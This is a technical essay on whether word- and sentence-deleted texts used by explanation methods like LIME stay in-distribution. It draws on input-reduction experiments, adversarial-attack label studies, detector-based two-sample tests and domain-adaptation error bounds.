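The second term does not depend on the classifier, so the error is smallest when f = q. This holds if the method chooses which words to delete without regard to their content, as LIME does. Accuracy is much less sensitive to the classifier's exact output. If q is 0.6, every output above 0.5 gives the same accuracy of 60%, the highest any classifier can reach.

Of the three rules, this one comes closest to what an explanation needs. If a classifier outputs the correct probability for both whole reviews and fragments, its output for a fragment equals its average output over the complete reviews that contain it. This is the consistency condition in *Explaining by Removing*, and neither of the other rules implies it. But nobody knows q for most fragments. One can approximate it by filling the gaps with words from a language model and averaging the classifier's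 outputs over the results. Hase and colleagues include a method like this, Marginalize, in their comparison. The classifier's errors on whole texts also affect this average, so it is better for revealing inconsistency than for finding the true probability.

### Lost information and strange input

Accuracy usually falls when researchers measure it on altered texts using the original texts' labels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) warns that such a fall combines the effects of lost information and the classifier's trouble with unfamiliar input.

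Comparing a classifier with people might separate the effect of missing evidence from the classifier's trouble with broken text. Suppose both get 95% of whole reviews right, but on altered versions, scored by the inherited label, the people get 80% and the classifier gets 70%. The people's 15-point loss is presumably due to missing evidence, so only the remaining 10 points of the classifier's 25-point loss are a sign that it handles broken text badly. Judging the classifier by its full 25-point loss would overstate the problem.

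The split is only approximate. People may find the fragments strange too, in which case their score understates how much information the fragments retain. A classifier can use patterns that people miss, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup texts, so it might be more accurate than they are on some fragments. The ideal benchmark would be the accuracy of someone who knew q for every fragment.

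Hooker and colleagues estimated how much information altered inputs retain by training new classifiers on them. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a constant colour. The accuracy of a classifier trained on whole images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. The altered images still held at least enough information for that accuracy, so lost information can account for only about 13 of the 76 points that the original classifier lost. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) criticises their wider method for favouring blurry explanations, but that criticism concerns how the method ranks explanations and presumably does not affect this comparison, because the pixels were chosen at random.

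Words are probably less redundant than pixels, since neighbouring pixels tend to look alike and a single "not" can reverse a review. Lost information should therefore explain more of the fall in accuracy for text than for images. Hase and colleagues reply that a single trained model leaves no doubt about why its output changed. This does not remove the confound either, because we can know why the output changed without knowing whether the new output is a bad answer.

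### Texts reduced to one or two words

An experiment in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) shows how far inherited-label accuracy can mislead in the other direction. The experiment used input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word that seems to matter least to the model's prediction and stops when the prediction would change. To find very short remnants, they followed up to five candidate deletions at a time instead of always deleting the least important word.

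The experiments used three tasks. In SQuAD, the model answers questions about a paragraph, and in VQA it answers questions about an image. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Only the question or hypothesis was shortened, to an average of 2.27 words in SQuAD, 1.50 in SNLI and 2.30 in VQA.

Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the originals and another answered the reduced versions.

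| Task | People on originals | People on reduced texts |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 |

The figures are percentages, except for SQuAD's, which are F1 scores that measure overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100. The models scored perfectly on the same reduced texts because the method keeps the prediction unchanged. Judged by the inherited label, the models kept all of their accuracy on texts that people often could not answer.

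The SNLI rows also show a weakness of human labels. Averaged over the three categories, people's accuracy fell from 69% to 47%, still above the 33% expected from guessing. But on entailment they did worse than chance, so they seem to have avoided that answer when the hypothesis was a fragment. Their better scores on the other categories may come partly from this habit rather than from information in the remaining words.

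The models' confidence fell slightly on the shortened SQuAD and SNLI inputs and rose on the VQA ones. In one SQuAD example, reducing the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did" raised confidence in the answer from 0.78 to 0.91. In another, the paragraph said where both the Panthers and the Broncos had practised for the Super Bowl. Deleting "Broncos" from the question made it impossible to know which team was meant. An output of about one half for each place would have been sensible, but the model's confidence stayed near 0.9.

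Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, which is hard to dispute for "did" but less clear for SNLI. They mention earlier work showing that SNLI's hypotheses contain patterns that let a model do well without seeing the other sentence. If "dancing" is more common in contradictions, then q for that fragment is not one third, and some confidence is justified. They also gave 50 reduced texts from each SNLI category to a different model, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Shared patterns in the training data could explain this agreement, which is higher than one would expect if outputs on fragments came mostly from the random seed.

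Input reduction also searches for shortened texts on which the model keeps its answer, whereas LIME deletes words at random. The experiment shows that a model can answer nearly empty texts confidently, and Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis. But the experiment doesn't estimate how common such answers are among the altered texts LIME generates.

They then trained the models further to be as uncertain as possible on reduced texts, treating "cannot tell" as the correct answer. Accuracy on whole examples hardly changed. Input reduction now stopped earlier, at 4.97 words on average in SQuAD, and people's F1 on the reduced questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61. In VQA, people's accuracy rose from 40.60% to 51.85%. In SNLI, it changed little and fell slightly for the neutral category. Training on texts randomly shortened to the same length did not help. Hase and colleagues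 instead trained models to predict each altered text's inherited label.

### How often alterations keep the label

Most evidence on whether an altered text keeps its correct label comes from research on adversarial attacks, which search for small changes to a text that make a classifier change its prediction. If the change also alters the correct label, the classifier's new prediction may be right. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. One of them changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

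People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The averages were 3.28 for the TextFooler attack and 2.70 for the other, both well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues regard as acceptable. When they tightened TextFooler's limits on meaning and grammar, its success rate against a BERT classifier of film-review sentences fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Many of the classifier's apparent failures had depended on bad synonyms or grammar, although stricter limits also leave an attack fewer changes to try. Preserving the meaning is a stricter requirement than preserving the label, since replacing an actor's name changes what a review says but not whether it is positive.

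In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had five crowd workers label each altered text and kept the text only if at least four chose the original label. According to the paper's summary, around 90% of the altered texts changed the meaning or misled the annotators. This overestimates label changes, because automatic filters had removed 60–80% of the texts before the workers saw them, either for failing to fool other classifiers or for having too many altered words. Of the remaining texts, 30–40% were rejected because fewer than four workers agreed, and 20–30% because the workers agreed on a different label.

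How much workers agreed depended heavily on the kind of change. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.50 for film-review sentences altered with typing errors but only 0.20 for those altered by TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. People can usually tell what a misspelled word was meant to be, but a wrong synonym leaves them unsure what the sentence meant.

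*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that can remove words as well as replace them. In a manual check of altered fact-checking texts, 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsensical, which the paper attributes largely to word removal. Almost all of these texts were made to fool a classifier trained to resist attacks, so they may have needed unusually heavy changes. By contrast, *EST-PRM* (2026) altered chains of mathematical reasoning in ways designed to keep the answer. Three annotators checked a sample of 500, and for one type of change the answer stayed the same in 99.2% of cases.

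These figures don't apply directly to LIME. Attacks select changes that mislead a classifier, and these probably change a text's correct label more often than random alterations do. But Wang and colleagues discarded texts with more than 15% of their words altered, while LIME deletes about half of a text's distinct words on average. LIME's neighbourhoods should therefore contain far more texts that nobody can label.

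Labelling thousands of fragments by hand is expensive, and researchers increasingly use language models instead. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o, which labelled 91.5% of unaltered film reviews correctly. Five attacks scored only 61–66% on a measure meant to show whether the altered reviews had kept their meaning. Three of those attacks scored 76–82% on news articles, perhaps because a few bad synonyms obscure an article's topic less than they obscure a reviewer's opinion.

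However, a language model may itself be unreliable on strange input, which is the problem its labels are meant to detect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether attacks on AI systems had succeeded with human labels, and found that distribution shifts reduced the models' performance to near chance. Judging attacks is quite different from labelling reviews, but the finding seems relevant. *DecisionRobust* (2026) takes a cautious approach, using two language models to check the labels of altered texts and then having people decide on every one.

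## When altered text counts as in-distribution

Rychener and colleagues report two experiments to show that texts stay in-distribution when they lose a sentence, but not when they lose scattered words. Whether the experiments support this depends on what "in-distribution" means. If P is the distribution of natural texts and Q the distribution of altered ones, researchers use the term in at least four ways:

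1. P and Q are equal, so every text is exactly as probable under one as under the other.
2. Every altered text could occur naturally.
3. Altered texts are about as probable under P as natural texts are.
4. A detector, meaning a classifier trained to separate altered texts from natural ones, does no better than guessing.

Rychener and colleagues define "in-distribution" as equality of distributions, but their experiments measure distances and the success of detectors. Equality implies the other three conditions, but none of them implies equality.

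The easiest requirement to meet is that altered texts could occur naturally. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) defines an out-of-distribution sample as one that the source could not generate. For a website where anyone can post anything, a strict reading of this definition excludes almost nothing, because some customer will eventually write "food was". People who build explanation methods usually want something stricter. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that LIME turns "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", and they have a language model fill the gaps so that all 20 altered texts are fluent. But fluency is weak evidence of how often such texts occur. In half of the 20, the language model picks words that should push the classifier towards a different label, a proportion set by the method's design and not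 by natural text.

A language model can also estimate how probable a text is, but this is not enough to check the third condition, because a source can produce highly probable texts and still differ greatly from natural text. Suppose the most common review on a website is "Great food!" and it makes up 1% of all reviews. A source that produced only this review would yield texts far more probable than a typical natural one, yet its total variation distance from natural reviews would be 0.99. (Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event, here the event that the review is "Great food!") Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, describe a real example of this problem, in which image-generating models assigned higher probability to images from other sources than to images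 from their own training source.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why this can happen. To judge whether x came from Q rather than P, one needs the ratio Q(x)/P(x), which P(x) alone does not determine. In their numerical example, P is a normal distribution centred on 0 and Q is one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally probable under P. But 2 is about seven times as probable under Q as under P, while −2 is only about 1/400 as probable.

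None of the four conditions depends on whether the text classifier's predictions are right. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) makes the same point about systems that monitor neural networks. Whether an input counts as in-distribution depends on the task and the training data, not on how accurate the network is.

### The neighbourhood of a single text

A passage of five sentences has 2⁵ = 32 subsets of sentences, so a method that deletes whole sentences can make at most 32 texts from it. Even if each of these made up one in a million natural texts, which is very generous for a long passage, together they would make up only 0.0032% of natural text but 100% of the neighbourhood. The total variation distance between the two distributions would therefore be at least 1 − 0.000032 = 0.999968, so they hardly overlap, however fluent the 32 texts are.

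By the same calculation, a source that always returns the original passage unaltered is also at a distance of almost 1 from natural text, even though the passage came from the training source and nobody would call it out-of-distribution. If in-distribution means having an equal distribution, then, the term can describe a source of texts but not a single text. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detection methods, likewise defines the term for one distribution relative to another. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* also distinguishes whether one instance belongs to the training data from whether a whole sample has the same distribution.

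This is a problem for the argument, because an explanation uses altered versions of a single text. If the premise requires those versions to be distributed like natural text, then no method can satisfy it. Deleting sentences would fail as badly as deleting words, and filling the gaps with a language model wouldn't help, because all the resulting texts would still share words with the same restaurant review.

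Researchers who test for a shift therefore alter many natural texts once each and compare the pooled collection with natural text. Q is now the distribution of a random natural text altered at random, and it could in principle be close to P. But the result describes only an average neighbourhood. If one review in a hundred had a neighbourhood of pure gibberish, this would change the pooled distribution by at most 0.01 in total variation, which a test could easily miss. So a test that finds no shift in the pooled texts doesn't rule out a large shift in the neighbourhood of the particular review someone wants to explain.

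Even with pooling, sentence deletion can change the distribution of passages. If natural passages have three to seven sentences, with each length equally common, deleting one sentence from each leaves passages of two to six. A fifth of the altered passages then have two sentences, which no natural passage has, so the difference in length alone makes the distance at least 0.2. Deletion can also remove the sentence that a later "he" or "this" refers to, although it may take careful reading to notice.

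### Distances between embeddings

In their first experiment, Rychener and colleagues compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text (768 numbers in the version of BERT they used). They took the embedding of a marker that BERT places at the start of every text, because many classifiers base their prediction on that embedding.

They randomly selected 10,000 Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. They computed embeddings for the original passages, for versions with one random sentence removed, and for versions with the same number of words removed at random. In a two-dimensional t-SNE map of all the embeddings, the passages with missing words formed a visibly different cloud from the originals, while those with a missing sentence mostly overlapped with them. The map is only suggestive evidence, because t-SNE keeps close neighbours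 together but can distort larger distances.

To put a number on the difference they used the Wasserstein distance,

W₁(P, Q) = min over π of E[‖x − y‖],

where π is any way of matching the probability in P with the probability in Q, and ‖x − y‖ is the distance between two matched embeddings. If each distribution is a heap of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, counted as the amount of earth times the distance it travels. The distance from the originals was 8.6 for word deletion and 4.1 for sentence deletion.

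Both kinds of altered passage lost the same number of words, so the comparison between them is fair. SQuAD's passages average 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences, so a typical deletion removed about 27 words. Deleting words scattered across the passage moved the embeddings about twice as far as deleting one continuous stretch. This is decent evidence that BERT's representation changes more when sentences are broken than when whole sentences are missing.

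It is much harder to say whether a distance of 4.1 is small. The scale of an embedding is arbitrary, and the paper doesn't report the distance between two samples of unaltered text for comparison. That distance would not be zero, because two finite samples never match exactly, and it could be quite large with 768 numbers per text. If two samples of unaltered text were typically 0.5 apart, 4.1 would be a substantial shift.

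The missing baseline could also be larger than 4.1. The altered passages seem to have come from the same 10,000 originals. The Wasserstein distance uses the matching with the smallest average distance, and one possible matching pairs each altered passage with its own original, so the result cannot exceed the average distance that the deletion moved an embedding. Two samples of different passages have no such pairs and might be further apart, even though both are unaltered. A fair test would use three separate sets of passages, one altered and two unaltered, and check whether the altered set is further from the first unaltered set than the second unaltered set is.

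The two numbers also can't be converted into total variation distances. Wasserstein distance depends on how far the embeddings move, while total variation distance depends only on how much probability moves. If a deletion shifted every embedding by the same tiny amount, the Wasserstein distance would be tiny, but the total variation distance could be as large as 1.

### Telling altered passages from originals

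Deleting 27 words alters a passage heavily, and Rychener and colleagues wondered whether this alone explained the result. In their second experiment, they deleted only five words, or one sentence, and trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell the embeddings of altered passages from those of originals. They trained it on 75% of the embeddings, tested it on the rest, and chose the maximum tree depth from six options without using the test set.

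They repeated this on four kinds of text with four language models: BERT, DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT), and RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which were trained on different tasks. Each cell below gives the detector's accuracy for word deletion, then for sentence deletion. Half of the embeddings came from altered passages, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Language model | Wikipedia | Amazon reviews | New York Times | Reddit |
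|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 / 0.57 | 0.81 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.59 | 0.79 / 0.59 |
| DistilBERT | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.56 |
| RoBERTa | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.87 / 0.76 | 0.87 / 0.76 | 0.86 / 0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.92 / 0.60 | 0.92 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.60 |

Five words are less than 4% of an average Wikipedia passage, but their absence was detectable most of the time for every model and every kind of text. LIME usually deletes a far larger share of the words, so its altered texts are presumably much easier to detect.

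After their first experiment, Rychener and colleagues conclude that "sentence sampling produces ID texts, for which normal accuracy can be expected". For sentences, the table supports a weaker conclusion. Their second experiment uses a classifier two-sample test, a method that *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses in general. Its null hypothesis is that P and Q are equal. If they are, no detector can beat guessing, and a detector's accuracy on n test texts varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). An accuracy several standard deviations above 0.5 is evidence that P and Q differ.

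By this standard, an accuracy of 0.57 is enough to reject equality at the 5% level if the test set contains at least about 140 texts. Rychener and colleagues do not state the size of their test set, but it was probably much larger. Their experiment therefore indicates that sentence deletion changes the distribution even in BERT's representations. They acknowledge that RoBERTa's results suggest a remaining shift, and elsewhere they claim only that deleting sentences reduces the shift, which the table supports well.

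They leave RoBERTa's behaviour to later work. ELECTRA's accuracies for sentence deletion are close to BERT's, even though BERT's training included a task about whether one passage follows another and ELECTRA's did not. The absence of that task from RoBERTa's training therefore probably doesn't explain why RoBERTa and BERT react differently to a missing sentence. ELECTRA's high accuracy for missing words plausibly comes from its training to spot words that another model had replaced, which rewards close attention to words that don't fit.

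The accuracies may even be slightly too low. Lopez-Paz and Oquab assume independent samples, but here the original of an altered test passage could be in the training set with the opposite label. The two embeddings are probably close together, so a detector that partly memorises its training set will tend to mislabel the altered passage as original. If deletion changed nothing, such a detector would do worse than guessing. Limiting tree depth makes memorising harder, but keeping both versions of a passage on the same side of the split would have been safer.

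It is also easy to reject the hypothesis that two sets of texts come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried their test on papers from a machine-learning conference, all of them natural text. In every comparison of two subject areas, such as Bayesian methods and neuroscience, a small neural network rejected equality in all runs, with at most 394 test papers. A detector can succeed because the topic, style or length differs, even if the texts are intact, so the size of the difference matters more than whether a test detects one.

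### From a detector's accuracy to a distance

A detector's accuracy gives a lower limit on the total variation distance, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let A be the set of texts that the detector flags as altered. It flags a share Q(A) of altered texts, correctly, and a share P(A) of natural texts, incorrectly. If half of the test texts are altered, its accuracy is

a = ½ [Q(A) + 1 − P(A)],

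and therefore

2a − 1 = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q).

The last step holds because the total variation distance is the largest difference in probability over all sets of texts, and A is one of those sets. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) states the rule in a form that also covers unbalanced data, and *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare generated data with real data. Outside language, *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) also uses a detector's accuracy to bound distribution shift.

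For BERT on Wikipedia, the rule gives a distance of at least 0.62 after word deletion and at least 0.14 after sentence deletion. A distance of 0.62 means that turning one distribution into the other would require moving 62% of its probability.

These figures are not corrected for sampling error. Michel and Näf correct for it by subtracting a margin that depends on the number of test passages and the detector's accuracy on each class. For example, with 2,500 altered and 2,500 original test passages and an accuracy of 0.57 on both, the lower bound at 95% confidence would be about 0.12 instead of 0.14.

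The bound equals the distance only for the best possible detector, which flags a text exactly when Q(x) is larger than P(x). Every other detector understates the distance, sometimes by a lot. Suppose someone shuffles the words of every review and trains a detector that only counts words. Each shuffled review has the same word counts as its original, so the detector can't do better than guessing and the bound is zero. But a person would recognise nearly all the shuffled reviews, so the real distance is close to 1. Two distributions can therefore be far apart even when a detector fails to distinguish them.

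Michel and Näf give an example with a random forest, the kind of detector that Rychener and colleagues used. Two artificial sources differed only in that 1% of the second came from a shifted distribution. On 10,000 points from each source, the forest classified 49.9% correctly, no better than guessing. But when Michel and Näf raised the threshold for flagging a point from the usual 0.5 to 0.7, the same forest gave clear evidence of a difference (p = 0.0009). The shift in this example is very small, but random deletion could realistically produce a few very strange texts among many ordinary ones, and overall accuracy is a poor way to find them.

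RoBERTa's results show how weak the BERT bound is. The alteration is the same whichever model computes the embeddings. Computing an embedding can lose differences between two sources of text but cannot create any, so Michel and Näf note that the distance between embeddings is never larger than the distance between the texts. RoBERTa's accuracy of 0.70 on Wikipedia therefore implies that the original and altered passages themselves are at least 0.40 apart. On the other three kinds of text, the bound is 0.52. The random forest with BERT's embeddings missed most of this difference, so its accuracy of 0.57 cannot show that passages with a missing sentence are nearly in-distribution as texts.

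It could still matter for a classifier built on BERT. If a classifier receives only BERT's embedding, differences between texts that the embedding doesn't preserve cannot affect its predictions. On this reading, the relevant distance is the one between embeddings, and sentence deletion looks considerably better for BERT than for RoBERTa. The 0.14 is only a lower bound on that distance too, because a random forest may not be the best detector for BERT's embeddings.

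### Testing the classifier that needs explaining

Training BERT further to make a classifier usually changes its embeddings. Training on sentiment, for example, might make them less sensitive to a missing article or more sensitive to a missing adjective. Rychener and colleagues tested the language models before any such training, so their distances and accuracies do not apply to the embeddings of the classifier that someone would want to explain.

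Repeating the test on the trained classifier's own embeddings would be easy, but altered texts could look in-distribution there even if they were not. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, for which none of its three labels was correct. Its internal representations of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats, because its training had never required it to separate the two. A standard method for detecting new kinds of input from these representations scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

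The classifier's confidence is no better as a substitute. Li and colleagues took a language model that classified pairs of sentences from one dataset with 96.3% accuracy and gave it pairs from two other datasets. They set the confidence threshold so that 95% of the familiar pairs would pass, and more than 90% of the unfamiliar pairs passed too. An ordinary but ambiguous review can produce an output near 0.5, and a text unlike anything in the training data can produce a high output.

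A better detector would help more, and recent work offers several designs. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) measures the gap between two collections of text by training a small GPT-2-style model on them from scratch. No earlier training influences the result, and the model can use grammar and style that a ready-made embedding may have lost. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) designs a similar test for small collections and keeps training and test documents strictly separate. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) compares collections by their entropy under language models, which is roughly how unpredictable each collection is.

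In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) compare two samples of text without training a detector. They pool the embeddings of both samples and count how often the nearest neighbour of a text from the reference sample also belongs to that sample. With 1,000 texts in each sample, this should happen about 500 times if the distributions are equal, and more often if they differ. Their statistic treats the two samples differently, which suits comparing a fixed body of natural text with a new set of altered texts. They tested it on data including human and machine-written text, but not on texts with deleted words.

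However, detectors don't transfer well. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa model matched or beat specialised detectors of machine-written text on the benchmark it was trained on, but did worse on others. Likewise, a detector trained on passages missing five words may perform badly on LIME's much more damaged texts. That failure wouldn't indicate how natural those texts are, so each kind of alteration needs its own test.

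This also applies to the sentence-based method that Rychener and colleagues propose. It starts with the versions missing the fewest sentences, but a five-sentence passage has only five versions missing exactly one. If the method uses ten altered texts, some must be missing two, and neither experiment covers those.

Even a perfect detector of altered text would not measure how often a classifier labels that text correctly, and Rychener and colleagues do not measure this either. If someone deleted every "the" from a set of restaurant reviews, a detector could spot nearly all of the altered reviews, yet a sentiment classifier might still label almost every one correctly. The imaginary classifier that needs a verb would mislabel every review that had lost its verb, but if only one review in twenty were altered this way, the change would be hard to detect in the pooled texts.

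## What closeness to natural text guarantees about accuracy

Let P be the distribution of natural texts and Q the distribution of altered ones. If P and Q are equal, Rychener and colleagues are right that a classifier keeps its accuracy, provided that a text's correct label does not depend on which distribution it came from. The classifier gives identical texts identical predictions, so its accuracy could differ only if the correct labels did. But realistic alterations rarely make P and Q equal, and deleting even one sentence left traces that a random forest could detect. The claim is therefore useful only if the classifier also stays accurate when Q is merely close to P. The relevant theorems come from domain adaptation, the study of how a classifier trained on data from one source performs on data from another.

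### A worst-case guarantee

Write h(x) for the label that the classifier predicts for a text x, f_P(x) for the correct label if x is a natural text, and f_Q(x) for the correct label if x is an altered one. Let E be the set of texts on which h disagrees with f_P, so that the classifier's error on natural text is P(E). The total variation distance TV(P, Q) limits how far P(E) and Q(E) can differ, so Q(E) is at most P(E) + TV(P, Q). A prediction for an altered text can be wrong only if the text is in E or the two labelling rules disagree about it. Therefore

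error on altered text ≤ error on natural text + TV(P, Q) + Q(f_P ≠ f_Q).

The last term is the share of altered texts to which the two rules give different labels. (If one text can have several correct labels, as happens with inherited labels, the term becomes the average difference in label probabilities.)

Suppose a classifier gets 95% of natural texts right and the distance is 0.14, the value calculated from BERT's embeddings for deleting one sentence. The error on altered text can then be as high as 5% + 14% = 19%, so accuracy is guaranteed to be at least 81%. If the labelling rules also disagree on 5% of the altered texts, the guarantee falls to 76%.

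*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives a theorem of the same form, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. The theorem adds a distance that the survey defines as twice the total variation distance, so the same numbers guarantee only 67% accuracy. The derivation above shows that the doubling is unnecessary for a classifier's error rate. The theorem also lets one count the label disagreements on either natural or altered text, whichever gives the smaller rate. The derivation above allows this too, if one applies the distance to the set on which h disagrees with f_Q.

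The bound could guarantee at most 81% accuracy here, because the detector's accuracy showed only that the distance is at least 0.14. A guarantee needs an upper limit, and Redko and colleagues note that one cannot estimate this distance from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. For deleting scattered words, where the distance was at least 0.62, the bound could guarantee at most 33%, which is worse than guessing between two categories.

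No better bound is possible from these quantities alone. If 14% of the probability in the natural distribution moves from texts the classifier gets right to fragments without a verb that it gets wrong, the distance is 0.14 and the error is exactly 19%. If the classifier gets those fragments right instead, the distance is the same but the error stays at 5%, so the distance limits how much an alteration can raise the error without predicting the actual increase.

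Using distances between embeddings instead of texts also requires an extra assumption. The passages were at least 0.40 apart after losing a sentence, as measured with RoBERTa, so a bound based on the texts could guarantee at most 55% accuracy. The BERT figure guarantees 81%, but only if texts with the same embedding have the same label probabilities in both collections. Suppose 95% of the natural reviews with a certain embedding are positive, but only 60% of the altered ones with that embedding are. A classifier that uses only the embedding must give them all the same label. If that label is positive, its accuracy on this group falls from 95% to 60%, even though the distance between the embeddings is zero. Redko and colleagues describe two papers from 2019 with examples where making two sources look alike to a classifier still leaves it with poor accuracy on the new source.

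### A distance tied to the classifier

Total variation distance counts every difference between two collections, including ones that no sentiment classifier would react to. In 2010 Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that ignores some of these differences. As Redko and colleagues state it, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on altered text ≤ error on natural text + ½d + 4√((2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ.

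The bound holds for every classifier in a chosen class H, such as all linear classifiers that use BERT's embeddings. Its terms are as follows:

- d is twice the largest difference, between the natural and the altered sample, in how often two classifiers from H disagree with each other. Half of d is never larger than the total variation distance between the two samples.
- V is the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of texts that the class can label in every possible way. A richer class has a larger V.
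- m is the number of unlabelled texts in each of the two samples.
- λ is the smallest total error, on natural and altered text added together, that any single classifier in H achieves.

Half of d equals 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy of the best detector that flags a text when two classifiers from H disagree about it. A random forest is not a detector of this kind, so the value of 0.14 could be too high or too low for this bound.

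The square-root term makes the bound useless at realistic sample sizes. Linear classifiers on 768 numbers have a VC dimension of 769. With 10,000 passages of each kind and 95% confidence, the term is about 4.9, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 195 million passages of each kind. If developers also train BERT's internal parameters, the class of possible classifiers is richer and the bound requires even more passages.

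More data can fix that problem, but λ would still be unknown. It comes from comparing h with h*, the classifier in H with the smallest total error on natural and altered text. If h is wrong about an altered text, then either h* is wrong too or h and h* disagree. They disagree on altered text at most ½d more often than on natural text, and on natural text they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on altered text is therefore at most its error on natural text plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on both kinds of text.

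Calculating λ requires the correct labels of the altered texts, and anyone who has those can measure the classifier's accuracy directly, without the theorem. One can sometimes tell that λ is large without labelling anything. If a fifth of the altered texts are fragments like "The food was", and their inherited labels are half positive and half negative, every classifier gets at least 10% of the altered texts wrong, so λ is at least 0.1.

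An example from Redko and colleagues shows why the bound must include λ. Points lie at equal small steps ξ along a line from 0 to 1. The odd-numbered points are the training data, all labelled 0, and the even-numbered points are the new data, all labelled 1. H contains the classifiers that output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Two such classifiers disagree only between their thresholds, and any such stretch holds almost equal shares of the odd and even points, so d is only ξ. Yet the best classifier for the odd points is wrong on nearly all the even ones.

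No point in this example has two labels, so this is covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input does not. The case of the classifier that needs a verb is similar if the detectors cannot recognise verbs.

Ben-David and colleagues also proved that, in general, a small d does not guarantee accuracy, even under covariate shift. However small d is, there are cases where any method that learns from labelled training texts and unlabelled new texts has at least a 50% chance of producing a classifier that is wrong on at least half of the new texts. Covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either if d is large. So if "in-distribution" means only that detectors of some limited kind cannot tell the new texts from the training texts, it does not guarantee accuracy.

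### How smooth the classifier would have to be

A different bound applies to the Wasserstein distances that Rychener and colleagues reported for BERT's embeddings. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, assume that the classifiers are K-Lipschitz, meaning that moving an embedding by a distance r changes the output by at most K × r. For two categories, their bound is

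error on altered text ≤ error on natural text + 2K × W₁(P, Q) + λ.

"Error" here is the average absolute difference between the output and the correct label, 0 or 1. It is not the share of wrong predictions, because a predicted label jumps from 0 to 1 at some point and no finite K could limit how fast it changes. The factor of 2 appears because the proof compares two classifiers, each of which can change by up to K per unit of distance. *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2021) contains a bound with the same factor. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) proves a similar result that isn't limited to two categories or to this measure of error. It also notes that the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance if any two different inputs count as one unit apart, which connects this bound to the simplest one.

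Even if λ is zero, the bound guarantees that the error rises by no more than ten percentage points only if 2K × W₁ is at most 0.1.

| Alteration | Wasserstein distance | Largest allowed K | Distance needed for an output to go from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence deleted | 4.1 | 0.012 | 82 |
| Same number of scattered words deleted | 8.6 | 0.0058 | 172 |

These classifiers are very smooth. BERT normalises its embeddings to a length of √768, about 27.7, before a final learned rescaling. If the rescaling leaves lengths roughly unchanged, no two embeddings are more than about 55 apart. The outputs for any two texts could then differ by at most about 0.68 for a classifier with K = 0.012, and by at most about 0.32 for one with K = 0.0058. Neither classifier could be highly confident both that a good review is positive and that a bad one is negative.

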